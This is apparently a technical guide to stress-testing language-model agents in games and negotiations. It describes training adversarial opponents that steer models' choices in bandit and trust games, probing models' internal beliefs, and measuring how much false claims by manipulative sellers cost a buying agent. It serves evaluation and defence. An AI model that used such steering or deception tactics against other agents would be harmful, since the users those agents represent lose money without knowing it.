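If the model stays fixed during the test, its opponent has a simpler problem than in an ordinary game, because the other side doesn't adapt. The tester can then use standard reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and shifts towards those that bring more reward. For the purchasing agent, the tester would fix the model version, instructions and temperature, and train a small program to play the supplier over thousands of ten-month games, with the supplier's profit as its reward. The tester would then stop the training and measure the profit in new games, because keeping the best of several trained suppliers partly selects for luck.

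Training an opponent against a language model is expensive because it takes many games. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) trained each opponent for a million steps against a small neural network that costs almost nothing to run. A million replies from Claude Opus 4.6 would cost about $15,000, and a careful tester would want to repeat the training with different settings.

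Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, used language models as the learners. In one of their games, two players exchange messages and then each claim some of a pile of coins. A private hand of rock-paper-scissors determines how much the coins are worth to each player. If the claims add up to more than the pile, the game divides the coins in proportion to the claims, so a player who always claims everything does well against one who holds back. Several open models, each trained only to raise its own payoff, became greedy in this game, in a simpler version without messages, and in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Agents trained this way could exploit OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, which ran with low reasoning effort and cooperated too readily.

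The researchers also trained an agent to cooperate while punishing greedy opponents, then froze it and let another agent learn against it. The learner failed to exploit the frozen agent and moved towards cooperation, which gave the learner a higher payoff. This is encouraging, although a different learner might still find a way to exploit the agent.

### Training against an imitation

A tester can avoid most of the practice games against the model itself by training the opponent against a small network that predicts the model's choices. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, developed this method for people, who can't sit through hundreds of thousands of practice games. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Testing in LLMs*, applied it to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 and DeepSeek-V3.

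Their first game is a two-armed bandit, a standard task in psychology in which a player repeatedly chooses between two options with uncertain rewards. The prompt describes the model as a space explorer who visits planet X or planet Y 100 times in search of gold. Before each visit, the opponent decides which planets will have gold, and its aim is to make the model visit X. It must put gold on each planet exactly 25 times, so it can't simply make X richer. The method has four steps:

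1. Record how the model plays without an opponent. Each planet paid out at random 25% of the time, and each model played 200 games, except GPT-4, which played 100.
2. Fit a recurrent network to those choices, with a separate network for each model. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running summary of it. Here it reads each choice and its reward and predicts the next choice.
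3. Train the opponent against the network by reinforcement learning. The opponent earns a point whenever the network chooses X, and it can read the network's running summary.
4. Play the opponent against the real model. The network no longer chooses anything, but it keeps reading the model's choices so that the opponent has an up-to-date summary of the model's experience.

| Model | Visits to X with random rewards | Visits to X against the trained opponent |
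|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 30% | 68% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 38% | 94% |
| GPT-4 | 57% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62% | 95% |

When Dezfouli and colleagues ran a similar task with 157 people, their opponent got participants to choose the target option 70% of the time. GPT-3.5 was about as easy to steer as those people, and the other three models were much easier.

The opponents succeeded because the models formed a rigid preference after early rewards. The opponents first put gold on X many times in quick succession. GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 and DeepSeek-V3 came to prefer X and rarely left it, so the opponents could use up Y's gold on turns when the network predicted a visit to X, and the models almost never saw that gold. The opponents also saved some of X's gold for when the preference began to fade. GPT-3.5 was harder to keep on X because it switched planets more often after finding nothing, and it began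 to explore once X's gold ran out.

GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 were rigid in the same way, although their averages in the first column don't show it. Without an opponent, they usually settled on one planet in each game, sometimes X and sometimes Y. The opponent only had to make sure that they settled on X.

The steering didn't necessarily reduce the gold the models earned. A player who always visits X collects exactly 25 rewards no matter how the opponent times them, and a player who chooses at random also averages 25. But the steering would matter if the planets were two sellers who offer the same number of discounts. A marketplace could time the discounts so that a buyer's agent sends nearly all its orders to the seller who pays the higher commission, and the user might never learn that the other seller was just as cheap.

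*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) reports the same habit in newer models. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek played the two-planet game without a trained opponent. At the least random setting, the models chose one planet at least 80% of the time in 90 to 97% of games. They switched after only 3 to 9% of unrewarded visits. Higher temperatures made them switch a little more often, but the pattern mostly remained.

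The rigid habit worked well when one planet was better, giving a reward 75% of the time compared with 25% for the other. In their better settings, the models collected about 73 or 74 rewards, while always choosing the better planet would average 75. The habit would therefore look like a strength in an ordinary test with stable rewards. Wang and colleagues limited the models to a one-token answer, so their results don't show whether models that reason first would be as rigid.

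### When resisting exploitation costs cooperation

Zhang and colleagues also trained opponents for a trust game, in which the model can gain by relying on the other player. In each of ten rounds, the model receives 20 units and sends as many as it likes to the opponent. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the opponent returns 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the tripled sum.

A model that sends nothing is guaranteed 200 units over the ten rounds. The table shows what it would earn by sending the same amount every round to a partner who returns nothing, and to one who returns just enough to make their earnings equal, where that is possible.

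| Units sent each round | Partner returns nothing | Partner equalises earnings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 200 |
| 5 | 150 | 150 |
| 10 | 100 | 200 |
| 20 | 0 | 300 |

The researchers fitted an imitation of each model to its play against a partner who made random repayments, then used the imitation to train two opponents. MAX was trained to earn as much as possible for itself, and FAIR to finish with equal earnings. Each opponent then played 50 games against the real model.

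MAX did best against GPT-3.5, earning 377 units, because GPT-3.5 kept investing even when it got little back. The 209 people in Dezfouli and colleagues' version also kept investing, and their opponent earned 273. Gemini 1.5 adjusted its investments to the repayments and finished with 224 units to its opponent's 205. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 invested so little that MAX occasionally had to make high repayments to keep them investing, and both models finished ahead of it.

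GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 were too cautious against FAIR. They reduced their investments over the ten rounds, even when FAIR made moderate repayments, and both sides earned little. People facing FAIR kept investing, and both sides earned a lot. A tester who had trained only MAX would have ranked GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 among the safest models without noticing the profit they gave up.

Part of that loss comes from FAIR's goal of equalising earnings. When a model sends only 5 units, FAIR can do this by returning nothing, which leaves the model with less than if it had kept everything. A partner who returned half of the tripled sum would have made even small investments profitable. The comparison between models is also limited because each faced its own opponents, some of which may have been better trained than others.

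An agent can also be hard to exploit and still play badly. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) includes an example from a 2023 study in which agents played a population of opponents. One agent trained by reinforcement learning had an exploitability of only 8.6, compared with 67.2 for an agent based on Gemma 3 27B, Google's open language model. But the reinforcement learning agent earned almost nothing on average, while the Gemma agent averaged 193.2. The reinforcement learning agent's overall score was also worse than that of a program that moved at random. Testers should therefore report the model's earnings against ordinary and cooperative partners as well as the amount a trained opponent wins.

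### Why the result is a lower bound

A trained opponent's winnings, like those of the best fixed strategy, are only a lower bound on what the best response would win. If a trained supplier makes $3,900 from the purchasing agent, a better supplier might make more.

The gap can be large even when the model's flaw is simple. Timbers and colleagues tested their learned opponent on a version of no-limit hold'em with four types of action, against three players simple enough that the researchers could calculate their exploitability exactly. They compared the learned opponent with local best response, an older method that looks a few moves ahead using a rule of thumb designed for poker. The table shows how much of the true exploitability each method found.

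| Player | Learned opponent | Local best response |
|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 100% | 99.7% |
| Always calls | 69% | 99.1% |
| Plays at random | 98.9% | 64.6% |

Each method missed about a third of one very weak player's losses. The poker rule of thumb did well against a player who always calls because it happened to fit that player. A tester with several kinds of opponent should run them all and report the highest winnings.

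A low result can mean that the model is strong or that the opponent is weak. One way to check is to train the same opponent against players with known flaws. If a supplier can make $5,000 from the agent that always places large orders, but the trained supplier makes only $4,000, the training method isn't reliable enough to test a language model. Another check is to compare the trained supplier with the best handwritten fixed strategy. If the trained supplier earns less, it has missed something.

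The tester should also vary the training. If the opponent's winnings are still rising when training stops, the tester has stopped too early. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains each exploiting opponent until its performance levels off and repeats the process from three random starting points. Dezfouli and colleagues tried 18 combinations of training settings in the two-option task and kept the opponent that did best against the imitation. The amount of training needed also indicates how hard a flaw is to find. Timbers and colleagues point out that a chess program with one obscure flaw and a program that always resigns have the same exploitability, since a perfect opponent beats both every time. But an opponent needs far more training to find the obscure flaw.

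Dewey and colleagues used best-response training to evaluate Solly, a program that learned Liar's Poker by playing against itself. Solly is a small neural network, not a language model. In Liar's Poker, players hold hidden digits and bid on how often a digit appears across all hands, and the others can raise or challenge the bid. The researchers used a reduced version in which each player holds three digits from 1 to 3.

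In a three-player game, the trained opponent won about 1 unit a round from a version of Solly with only 10,000 steps of training, but about 0.25 from later versions. Since the same method easily beat the early Solly, the drop is probably due to Solly's improvement rather than the opponent's weakness. An opponent with layers four times as large did no better, which supports this explanation, although Dewey and colleagues still call the figure a lower bound on how much an opponent could win.

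In the two-player game, the trained opponent won an average of $12 per 100 hands from Solly, with a standard error of $3. Elite human players were $4 ahead after 100 hands, with a standard error of $10, so their games couldn't show whether Solly had a weakness.

Solly also beat two language models over 1,000 hands each, winning $19 per 100 hands from GPT-4.1 and $9 from OpenAI's o3. Solly wasn't trained to exploit either model, so an opponent that was would probably win more. In Leduc poker, a tiny version of poker, Timbers and colleagues found that a near-perfect player won 0.72 chips a game from a flawed agent, while an opponent trained against that agent won about 2.2. GPT-4.1 and o3 both bid according to probabilities and generally assumed that nobody was bluffing, and an opponent trained against them might learn to exploit this.

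### When the imitation misleads

An opponent's winnings against an imitation of a model don't give a lower bound on how exploitable the model is, because the imitation may be easier or harder to beat. Evidence about the model has to come from games against the model itself. Dezfouli and colleagues' opponent got an imitation of people to choose the target option 76.4% of the time, but real people chose it only 70% of the time.

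An opponent trained on the wrong imitation can do little better than chance. Dezfouli and colleagues trained one opponent to exploit people and another to exploit Q-learning, a simple learning algorithm, in the same task. Each opponent got its intended target to choose the option it was promoting more than 70% of the time. When the researchers swapped the targets, the figures fell to 55.2% and 58.1%, compared with 50% expected by chance. A tester who fitted the imitation badly could get a similar result and wrongly conclude that the model was hard to exploit.

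The trained opponent creates situations that rarely came up while the tester was collecting data, so a network that predicts the model's ordinary choices well can still be wrong about how the model would react to the opponent. For example, a partner who repays at random will seldom be generous for five rounds and then return nothing. The opponent may learn to exploit the network's errors in these situations. Dezfouli and colleagues used very small networks to limit this problem. They also suggest adding the games against the opponent to the data, fitting the network again, retraining the opponent, and repeating until the opponent succeeds against the real player. They expect this to work often but haven't proved it. The network also becomes out of date when the model's version changes.

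A good imitation can also help predict who is vulnerable before anyone trains an opponent. *Attractor Inversion*, a 2026 conference paper by George, Iyer and colleagues, fitted networks with only four internal units to people's choices in the two-option task and in a second task. How a person's preferences behaved in ordinary play predicted how easily a trained opponent would steer that person (correlation −0.60), and 36% of the participants resisted. These results are for people, but a tester could try the same analysis on a language model's logs with almost no extra work.

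### Tests of current models

Few researchers have published tests of current models against trained opponents. Zhang and colleagues' four models date from 2022 to 2024, and Wang and colleagues did not test the newer models in their study against an opponent.

In *Learning to Lie* (2025), an agent trained by reinforcement learning harmed teams of people by choosing when to give them wrong answers. The researchers then replayed its right and wrong answers to several language models and asked them to decide how much influence each team member should have. The attacks hurt the models too. The most vulnerable were o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which reason before answering, even though DeepSeek-R1 did best on the task overall. A replayed attack can't react to the model it faces, so an opponent trained against these models might do more damage.

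Another option is to prompt a language model to act as the opponent. In *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025), GPT-5.4-mini studies the past decisions of a system built on GPT-5.4 and picks trivia questions to try to make that system accept wrong answers or reject right ones. The paper describes this opponent as a realistic stand-in for an optimal adversary. Prompting takes much less compute than training, but the opponent learns only from the record it reads, so its failure to exploit a model would be weak evidence that the model is safe.

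## Finding which step fails: reading the situation, forming a belief or choosing an action

A trained opponent shows how much a model can lose, but the size of the loss doesn't tell a tester what to repair. Suppose a purchasing agent places a large order with a supplier who has shipped cheap parts three months in a row, and the next batch is cheap too. The agent could have gone wrong at any of three steps:

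- Observation: it misread the delivery record and took the cheap parts for good ones.
- Belief: it read the record correctly but still expected good parts next month.
- Action: it expected cheap parts and ordered large anyway.

The company loses the same amount in each case. A clearer delivery record might help an agent that misread the old one, but it wouldn't help an agent that already expects cheap parts.

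### A correct belief with a losing action, and the reverse

Kuhn poker is small enough to work through by hand. The deck has three cards: a Jack, a Queen and a King. Two players each put one chip in the pot and receive one card. Either player can then bet one more chip, and the other must match the bet (call) or give up the pot (fold). After a call, the higher card wins.

Suppose the model holds the Queen and doesn't bet, and then the opponent bets. The pot now holds three chips, and calling costs one. Compared with folding, calling gains three chips if the opponent has the Jack and loses one if the opponent has the King. If *p* is the probability of a Jack, calling is worth 3*p* − (1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 1 chips more than folding, so the model should call whenever *p* is above 25%.

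Suppose this opponent bets with every card. The bet then gives no information about which card they hold, so the Jack and the King are equally likely, and calling is worth one chip more than folding on average. Here is how three models might handle the hand.

| Model | Stated chance of a Jack | Choice | Average loss compared with the best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% (correct) | Folds | 1 chip |
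| B | 5% (wrong) | Folds | 1 chip |
| C | 90% (wrong) | Calls | 0 |

Models A and B get identical results in every hand. B's fold makes sense given its belief, so better information about the opponent should help it. A already has the right information but doesn't act on it.

Model C has a wrong belief but still makes the best choice, so its score against this opponent would never reveal the fault. Against an opponent who always bets with the King but bluffs with only one Jack in nine, the chance of a Jack after a bet is 10%, and calling loses an average of 0.6 chips more than folding. By calling, the model would still win one in ten of these hands, so a short run of games could hide the mistake.

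In Akata and colleagues' battle of the sexes, GPT-4 behaved like Model A when it predicted that the other player would alternate but kept choosing its own favourite. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) describes a case closer to Model C. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model that reasons in writing before it answers, played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against five fixed opponents, with 50 games against each. The researchers cut off its reasoning after every sentence and asked it two multiple-choice questions, one about which kind of opponent it faced and one about whether to cooperate or defect.

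When the opponent chose at random, the model identified it correctly only 26% of the time by the end of its reasoning, but still gave the best action a probability of 87%. The model tended to defect when it was unsure, and always defecting is the best response to random play.

The same tendency hurt the model against tit-for-tat, where cooperating is best. The probability of the best action fell from 71% before reasoning to 35% afterwards. In 94.6% of the rounds that ended with the wrong belief about the opponent, the model had the right answer earlier in its reasoning. Some of these errors may be reasonable, because the prompt showed only the last ten rounds, and if both players defected in all ten, tit-for-tat looks exactly like an opponent that always defects.

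### Measuring how wrong a belief is

To score a belief, a tester needs a correct one to compare it with. A common choice is the equilibrium posterior, meaning the probabilities a player should hold if the opponent plays an equilibrium strategy. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence, gives these numbers. In the Kuhn poker hand above, an equilibrium opponent always bets with the King and bluffs with one Jack in three. Before the bet, the two cards are equally likely, so the chance of a Jack after the bet is:

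$$P(\text{Jack} \mid \text{bet}) = \frac{\tfrac12 \times \tfrac13}{\tfrac12 \times \tfrac13 + \tfrac12 \times 1} = \frac14$$

At exactly 25%, calling and folding earn the same on average, so the model cannot exploit this opponent either way.

Total variation distance measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. It adds up the differences for every possibility and halves the sum:

$$\text{TVD}(p,q) = \frac12 \sum_x |p(x) - q(x)|$$

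The distance is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. It is also how much probability a player would have to move to correct the belief. Model A gives a Jack 50% and a King 50%, while the equilibrium posterior gives them 25% and 75%. Model A's distance is therefore half of 0.25 + 0.25, which is 0.25. Model B's distance is 0.20 and Model C's is 0.65.

Model A therefore scores worse than Model B, although A's belief about the opponent is correct in the example and B's is wrong. The equilibrium posterior is the correct belief only against an opponent who plays the equilibrium strategy. A tester who knows the opponent's actual strategy should calculate the posterior from that strategy.

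### Scoring every decision in five games

In *Instrumenting Failure*, Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) applied these measures to Qwen2.5 14B, OLMo 2 13B and Mistral Nemo 12B, three open models from 2024. The models played five two-player zero-sum games with hidden information: Kuhn poker, Leduc poker, Liar's Dice with one die per player, Goofspiel (a card game with secret bids) and Dark Hex (a board game in which players can't see each other's pieces).

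The reference strategy came from CFR+, an algorithm that plays against itself and shifts towards actions that would have earned more. The strategy's exploitability was at most 0.013% of each game's largest payoff. The researchers used it to calculate the equilibrium posterior and to value the rest of the game after each action. It was also one of the four opponents, along with a player that always bets, an agent trained by playing against itself, and an agent designed to respond optimally to the reference strategy.

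At each decision, the researchers asked the model for an action. They then sent a separate request that described the same situation, left out the model's action, and asked for the probabilities of whatever the opponent was hiding. Each model played 10,000 hands of every game against every opponent at temperature 0, with no memory of earlier hands.

The average distance between the stated beliefs and the equilibrium posterior was 0.250 for Qwen, 0.283 for OLMo and 0.288 for Mistral. All three did better than a player that spreads its probability evenly (0.342 to 0.353), but worse than one that starts each hand with the correct probabilities and never updates them (0.167 to 0.180).

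This comparison includes the first decision in each hand, where a model can score well by restating the starting odds. On later decisions, the models' distances rose to between 0.420 and 0.428, about the same as the 0.417 to 0.491 for the player that never updates. The models inferred little from the opponent's moves, even though the prompt asking for their beliefs explained the update in three steps.

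The researchers then checked whether each action was a best response to the belief the model had stated. A random action often agrees with a belief by accident, which happens half the time in Kuhn poker and 12% of the time in Liar's Dice, where there are more options. Across the games, chance agreement was about 36 to 38%, while OLMo's actions agreed with its beliefs 39% of the time, Mistral's 43% and Qwen's 53%. In the combinations of game and opponent where the model's action mostly changed with the situation, agreement was 0.19 above chance for Qwen, 0.17 above for Mistral and 0.04 below for OLMo.

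### Actions that never change

In some games, a model's action didn't depend on the situation. Kingston and colleagues compared decisions with the same legal actions and turn order to see whether the model's choice changed with its cards or the earlier moves. The reference strategy's preferred action changed in 38 combinations of model, game and opponent. In 10 of these the model's action never changed, in 8 it always responded to the situation, and in the other 20 it responded only at some decisions.

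Four of the ten cases were OLMo playing Kuhn poker, where it played a Jack exactly as it played a King against all four opponents. Its stated beliefs changed with the situation, which suggests that it had read the prompt and went wrong in choosing the action. Another four were Mistral playing Leduc poker. When the researchers reversed the order of the options in the prompt, Mistral's choices in that game stayed the same, so it was repeating a particular action rather than picking whichever option came first.

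These results depend heavily on the settings. At temperature 0.2, OLMo's choices in Kuhn poker were no longer constant at any decision. Across all combinations that allowed the check, including those where the reference strategy was also constant, the number with a constant action fell from 16 to 5. Some of that change may be random variation rather than a response to the cards. The belief scores barely changed, with distances of 0.252 to 0.298. A tester should therefore run this check at the temperature at which the model will be used.

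Constant actions also make the agreement scores misleading. A model that always calls will agree with its stated belief whenever that belief happens to favour calling, which says nothing about whether it used the belief. Kingston and colleagues therefore withhold a belief score, and print the reason, in any of these situations:

- The program can't calculate the score reliably, for example because there are fewer than 30 usable decisions.
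- The model never saw two different situations that it could have told apart, so nobody can know whether it would have responded to a change.
- The correct belief changed between situations, but the model gave the same action and stated the same belief every time.

The first two reasons are limits of the test, and the last is a finding about the model. The rule kept 123 of the 180 belief scores, including all of those from Kuhn poker, Leduc poker and Liar's Dice. It removed most of those from Goofspiel and Dark Hex, where nothing is random, so a model at temperature 0 facing a predictable opponent plays nearly the same game every time.

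The rule doesn't exclude scores for a constant action alone if the stated belief changes. It therefore kept OLMo's scores in Kuhn poker, so the researchers also reported agreement separately for the cases where the action mostly responded. The study covers three fairly small models that did not reason before answering, with one prompt format each, so its results are weak evidence about current frontier models. The checks would work on any model.

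### Reading beliefs from inside the model

A model's stated belief may differ from the information it has when it chooses an action. As a model processes a prompt, it computes numbers called activations, which researchers can search for information the model never states. One way to search them is with a linear probe, a formula that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers train the weights to predict a fact they already know, such as the opponent's card, and then test the formula on new games.

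In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. The models played repeated two-action games, a three-player version of Kuhn poker with 20 cards, and The Chameleon, in which players give one-word clues and try to find the one player who doesn't know the secret word. The researchers read the activations at the end of the prompt, just before the model chose its action, and separately asked the model in words the question the probes were trained to answer.

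The probes were more accurate than the models' answers in four of the five tasks, including estimating an opponent's strategy and guessing an opponent's card. The exception was identifying the secret word in The Chameleon, where the researchers couldn't use a trained probe, so they compared the activations with the model's own representations of the candidate words.

The decoded beliefs were less accurate when the opponent's behavior was more complex. When the prompt described two possible types of opponent, probes on the larger models identified the right one in more than 75% of games. When each type also behaved differently in "red" and "blue" rounds, accuracy fell below 65% (chance is 50%). The beliefs also responded less to new evidence as games went on. In the repeated games, the correlation between the actual updates and those that Bayes' rule requires fell to less than half its initial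 value by round ten, so a test that lasts only a few rounds would miss this decline.

### What acting on the beliefs would have earned

Sobotka and colleagues then calculated what each model would have earned in the repeated two-action games by playing the best response to its decoded belief, and the payoff would have been higher in about 95% of games. This count includes small gains, so the size of the gap is more informative. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a perfect response to the opponent scores 100, Llama 3.1 70B scored about 34, while best responses to its decoded beliefs would have scored about 97. The models also fell short of the best response to the beliefs they stated in words.

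Part of the explanation is a bias toward the label A, which has nothing to do with strategy. Llama often gave the best action a probability above 90% when it was labelled A, but a much lower probability when it was labelled B, even if the decoded belief clearly favoured B. Listing B first made no difference, so the bias was toward the letter and not the position.

Writing the decoded belief into the prompt changed the models' actions a great deal and reduced their preference for the letter A, but it did not reliably raise payoffs in any of the three kinds of game. When a model has good information but plays badly, a tester can't assume that adding the information to the prompt will fix the problem.

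Newer models did better in the simplest games. GPT-5.4 mini could have raised its payoff by best responding to its own stated beliefs in only 8.5% of two-action games, but in 28.1% of three-action games. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned before answering, mostly lost the preference for particular letters and stated more accurate beliefs in almost every task. Their updates still drifted away from Bayes' rule over long games, but more slowly. The 95% figure therefore describes three open models in one simple kind of game, and a tester shouldn't expect the same gap in a current frontier model.

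### What separate questions and probes can show

Asking for a belief in a separate request takes little work and can be done with any model, including those that companies offer only as a service. But if the action and the stated belief disagree, the model may be ignoring its belief when it acts, or it may be acting on a different belief that it didn't state. Differences in wording between the two requests can cause the model to act on a different belief. Kingston and colleagues' request for a belief told the model to assume an opponent who couldn't be exploited, while their request for an action didn't describe the opponent. A better test would describe the opponent identically in both requests, which the researchers plan to do next. The actions agreed with the equilibrium posterior about as far above chance as they did with the stated beliefs, so there was no sign that the models were acting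 on a more accurate belief than the one they gave.

Asking a model for its belief in the same conversation as its action can change the action, as it did for GPT-4 in the battle of the sexes.

Probes avoid the wording problem but require access to the model's activations, which usually means an open model. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. For example, an agent's activations might reveal the supplier's home city even if the city doesn't affect any of the agent's orders.

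A probe can also calculate part of the answer itself instead of reading it from the model. To check for this, Sobotka and colleagues trained an equally simple formula on the raw facts in the prompt. It did no better than chance at finding a game's equilibrium or the opponent's type, so the models must have done some of that calculation. But it was nearly as accurate as the probe at finding the opponent's strategy, which a player can estimate by counting past moves. The 95% result is based on this simpler estimate, so it shows that the models failed to use information that was easy to get from the prompt. It is weaker evidence that they had worked out something difficult and then ignored it.

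Researchers can test whether a belief affects the action by changing the model's activations. Sobotka and colleagues shifted them in the direction that the probe associated with a different opponent. In the repeated games, this moved the model's choices towards what it would have played against that opponent in around 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. For gpt-oss in poker, the effect was close to chance. Either the models make little use of the belief, or the probe found only part of what they use. The researchers argue that both amount to the same failure, because the model had accurate information and didn't act on it.

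Another result raises doubts about whether a model always forms a belief before it acts. In the hardest version of the opponent-type test, the probes did worst at identifying the type, yet Llama chose the best action 94% of the time. The researchers suggest Llama may have gone straight from the history and payoffs to an action. The three steps are a useful way to organise tests, but a model's internal processing may not follow them.

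Comparing payoffs avoids much of this uncertainty. In the last month of the purchasing game, a large order earns more than a small one only if the chance of good parts is above 3/7, or about 43%. Suppose an agent says that the chance is 30% and orders large. At 30%, the large order earns $20 on average and the small one $65. If the estimate is accurate, a program that used it to choose the better order would earn $45 more on average, whatever happened inside the model.

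### From symptom to repair

A tester without access to activations can locate most faults with four checks:

1. Change one fact that should matter, such as the quality of the last delivery, and see whether the stated belief and the action change.
2. Compare the stated belief with one calculated from the opponent's known behaviour.
3. Calculate the best response to the stated belief and compare its payoff with that of the model's own choice.
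4. Put the correct belief in the prompt and see whether the choice improves.

Giving a model more information does not always correct a bad belief. When Kingston and colleagues gave their models a summary and a transcript of recent hands, the models' actions varied more in most games, but their stated beliefs moved slightly further from the equilibrium posterior. The researchers suggest training a model on the property it lacks or handing the choice of action to separate planning software. Sobotka and colleagues also recommend separating the estimate from the decision.

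The table combines these suggestions with the faults described above. The experiments tested only the repairs that add beliefs or extra history to the prompt, so the others in the last column still need testing. A later section covers repairs by training.

| Symptom | Likely failing step | Repair worth trying |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the stated belief nor the action changes when an important fact changes | Observation | Put the key facts in a short, fixed format and ask the model to restate them |
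| The stated belief stays near the starting odds after the opponent has acted | Belief | Have a program calculate the odds, or train the model on the accuracy of its estimates |
| Beliefs are accurate early in a long game and respond too little later | Belief | Recalculate the estimate from the full record each round |
| The model reaches the right belief while reasoning and then drops it | Belief | Store the estimate outside the reasoning and require new evidence to change it |
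| The belief is wrong but the action is right | Belief, with no loss yet | Test against an opponent for whom the same belief leads to a bad choice |
| The belief changes with the situation but the action doesn't | Action | Let the model reason before answering, and repeat the test at the temperature used in practice |
| The action follows a letter or a position in the list | Action | Shuffle the labels and the order, and let the model reason first |
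| The best response to the stated belief earns more than the model's own choice | Action | Let a program choose the action from the stated belief, or train the model on payoffs |

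## Testing for manipulation in negotiations and markets

In the games discussed so far, opponents could hurt a model only through their moves, such as shipping cheap parts or timing rewards. In a negotiation, they can also influence it by what they say. A seller can invent a rival buyer, act offended or promise an impossible delivery date without changing the price. A company that lets an agent negotiate needs to know how much these tactics could cost.

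### What counts as manipulation

An opponent manipulates a model when it changes the model's choice in a way that harms the user, by means other than a better offer. A seller who wins an order by cutting the price isn't manipulating the model, because a lower price is a better offer. Warning the model that a cheaper part won't fit the user's machine isn't manipulation either, because the warning helps the user. A sob story that leaves the price unchanged doesn't count, because it costs the user nothing.

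The definition leaves out intent because testers can measure choices and costs but can't observe intent. It therefore covers some tactics that most people consider ordinary bargaining, such as opening with a very high price. Testers should report those separately from lies, since a company might complain to a marketplace about a false claim but not about a high opening price.

### Measuring the cost

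To measure manipulation, the tester runs the same negotiation twice, once with a neutral seller and once with a manipulative one, and compares the user's surplus, which is what the item is worth to the user minus the price they pay.

Suppose the agent is buying an item worth $100 to it. The tester writes two sellers, one neutral and one manipulative, as simple programs that would each accept as little as $60. Each opens at $95 and drops the price by $5 whenever the agent refuses, down to that minimum. The neutral seller only names prices, while the manipulative seller also falsely claims that another customer is about to buy the item.

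The agent refuses the neutral seller five times and pays $70, for a surplus of $30. It refuses the other seller twice and pays $85, for a surplus of $15. The manipulation cost is the difference between the average surpluses:

$$M = \bar S_{\text{neutral}} - \bar S_{\text{manipulative}} = 30 - 15 = 15$$

The false claim therefore cost the user $15, half of the surplus. Both sellers offered the same prices in the same order, so a consistent difference must come from what they said. A tester can also use language models as sellers, which is more realistic, but then the manipulative seller may also make different offers. The tester should record every offer to see how much of the difference comes from prices.

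Failed negotiations should count as zero surplus, or as the surplus the buyer would get from its next-best option. Suppose the agent reaches a deal with the manipulative seller 80% of the time, at $75, and walks away otherwise. Its average surplus is $20, so the manipulation cost is $10. Comparing only the prices of completed deals would understate the cost as $5.

Counting deals is also a poor substitute for measuring surplus. In *TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026), simulated countries negotiated tariffs and trade shares, and a program then carried out the agreements, limiting deliveries to what each exporter could produce. An agent with ordinary step-by-step prompting reached agreement 75% of the time but scored 57.1 on an index of economic health, while an agent that learned from the results of its earlier agreements scored 68.8. A purchasing test should likewise calculate surplus from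 what the supplier delivers, because a manipulative supplier may promise more than it delivers.

If prices have a standard deviation of $15, running 30 negotiations with each seller gives an estimate of the manipulation cost that is accurate to within about $8, and running 100 with each narrows that to about $4.

Some of the sellers' warnings should be true, because a test with only dishonest sellers would reward an agent that ignores everything it hears. When the price is $85, the agent can take a surplus of $15 now or hold out for a surplus of $30 and risk losing the item. It should accept if the chance of losing the item is above 50%. But an unsupported claim about a rival buyer is weak evidence, because the seller can make it freely and benefits from it whether or not it is true. Economists call such statements cheap talk. The true warnings should come with something the agent can check,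 such as a stock count, so that the tester can see whether the agent checks it.

### Three losses that look alike

An agent that pays $85 may have believed a lie, bargained poorly, or given in because its training rewarded agreeable answers. These faults need different repairs, and two extra sellers can help tell them apart. One makes the false claim to an agent whose instructions include the truth. The other only complains that the agent is being unfair. All the sellers follow the same price schedule. The table shows illustrative prices for three agents, each with one fault.

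| Agent's fault | Neutral seller | False claim | False claim, truth supplied | Complaint without a claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believes the lie | $70 | $85 | $70 | $70 |
| Bargains badly | $85 | $85 | $85 | $85 |
| Wants to please | $70 | $70 | $70 | $85 |

The agent that bargains badly has a manipulation cost of zero, although it overpays every time. A tester who looked only at the difference between sellers would miss this, so the report should also include the surplus with the neutral seller. Real agents will often have more than one of these faults.

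The complaint shows that an agent gives way to displeasure, but not why. To find out whether training caused this, a tester could compare the model before and after the stage of training that makes it agreeable. Developers rarely release both versions, so outsiders can usually make this comparison only with open models.

### Losing to a counterpart who isn't manipulative

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) studied negotiations in which neither side was manipulative. Two copies of Qwen3-235B, a large open model, bargained over a car. The deal had ten terms, including the price, delivery date, model and warranty, and each agent privately weighted how much each term mattered to it. Each agent's score for a deal ranged from 0, the point at which the agent would walk away, to 1, its ideal deal. In some conditions, an agent also received a ranked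 list of the other side's priorities. Each condition had 100 negotiations.

| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | Negotiations without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When the seller knew the buyer's priorities, the buyer's score rose by 0.069 and the seller's fell by 0.044, even though the seller should have been able to charge more for what the buyer valued most. The buyer's gain is more than three standard errors, but the seller's loss is less than two and could be due to chance.

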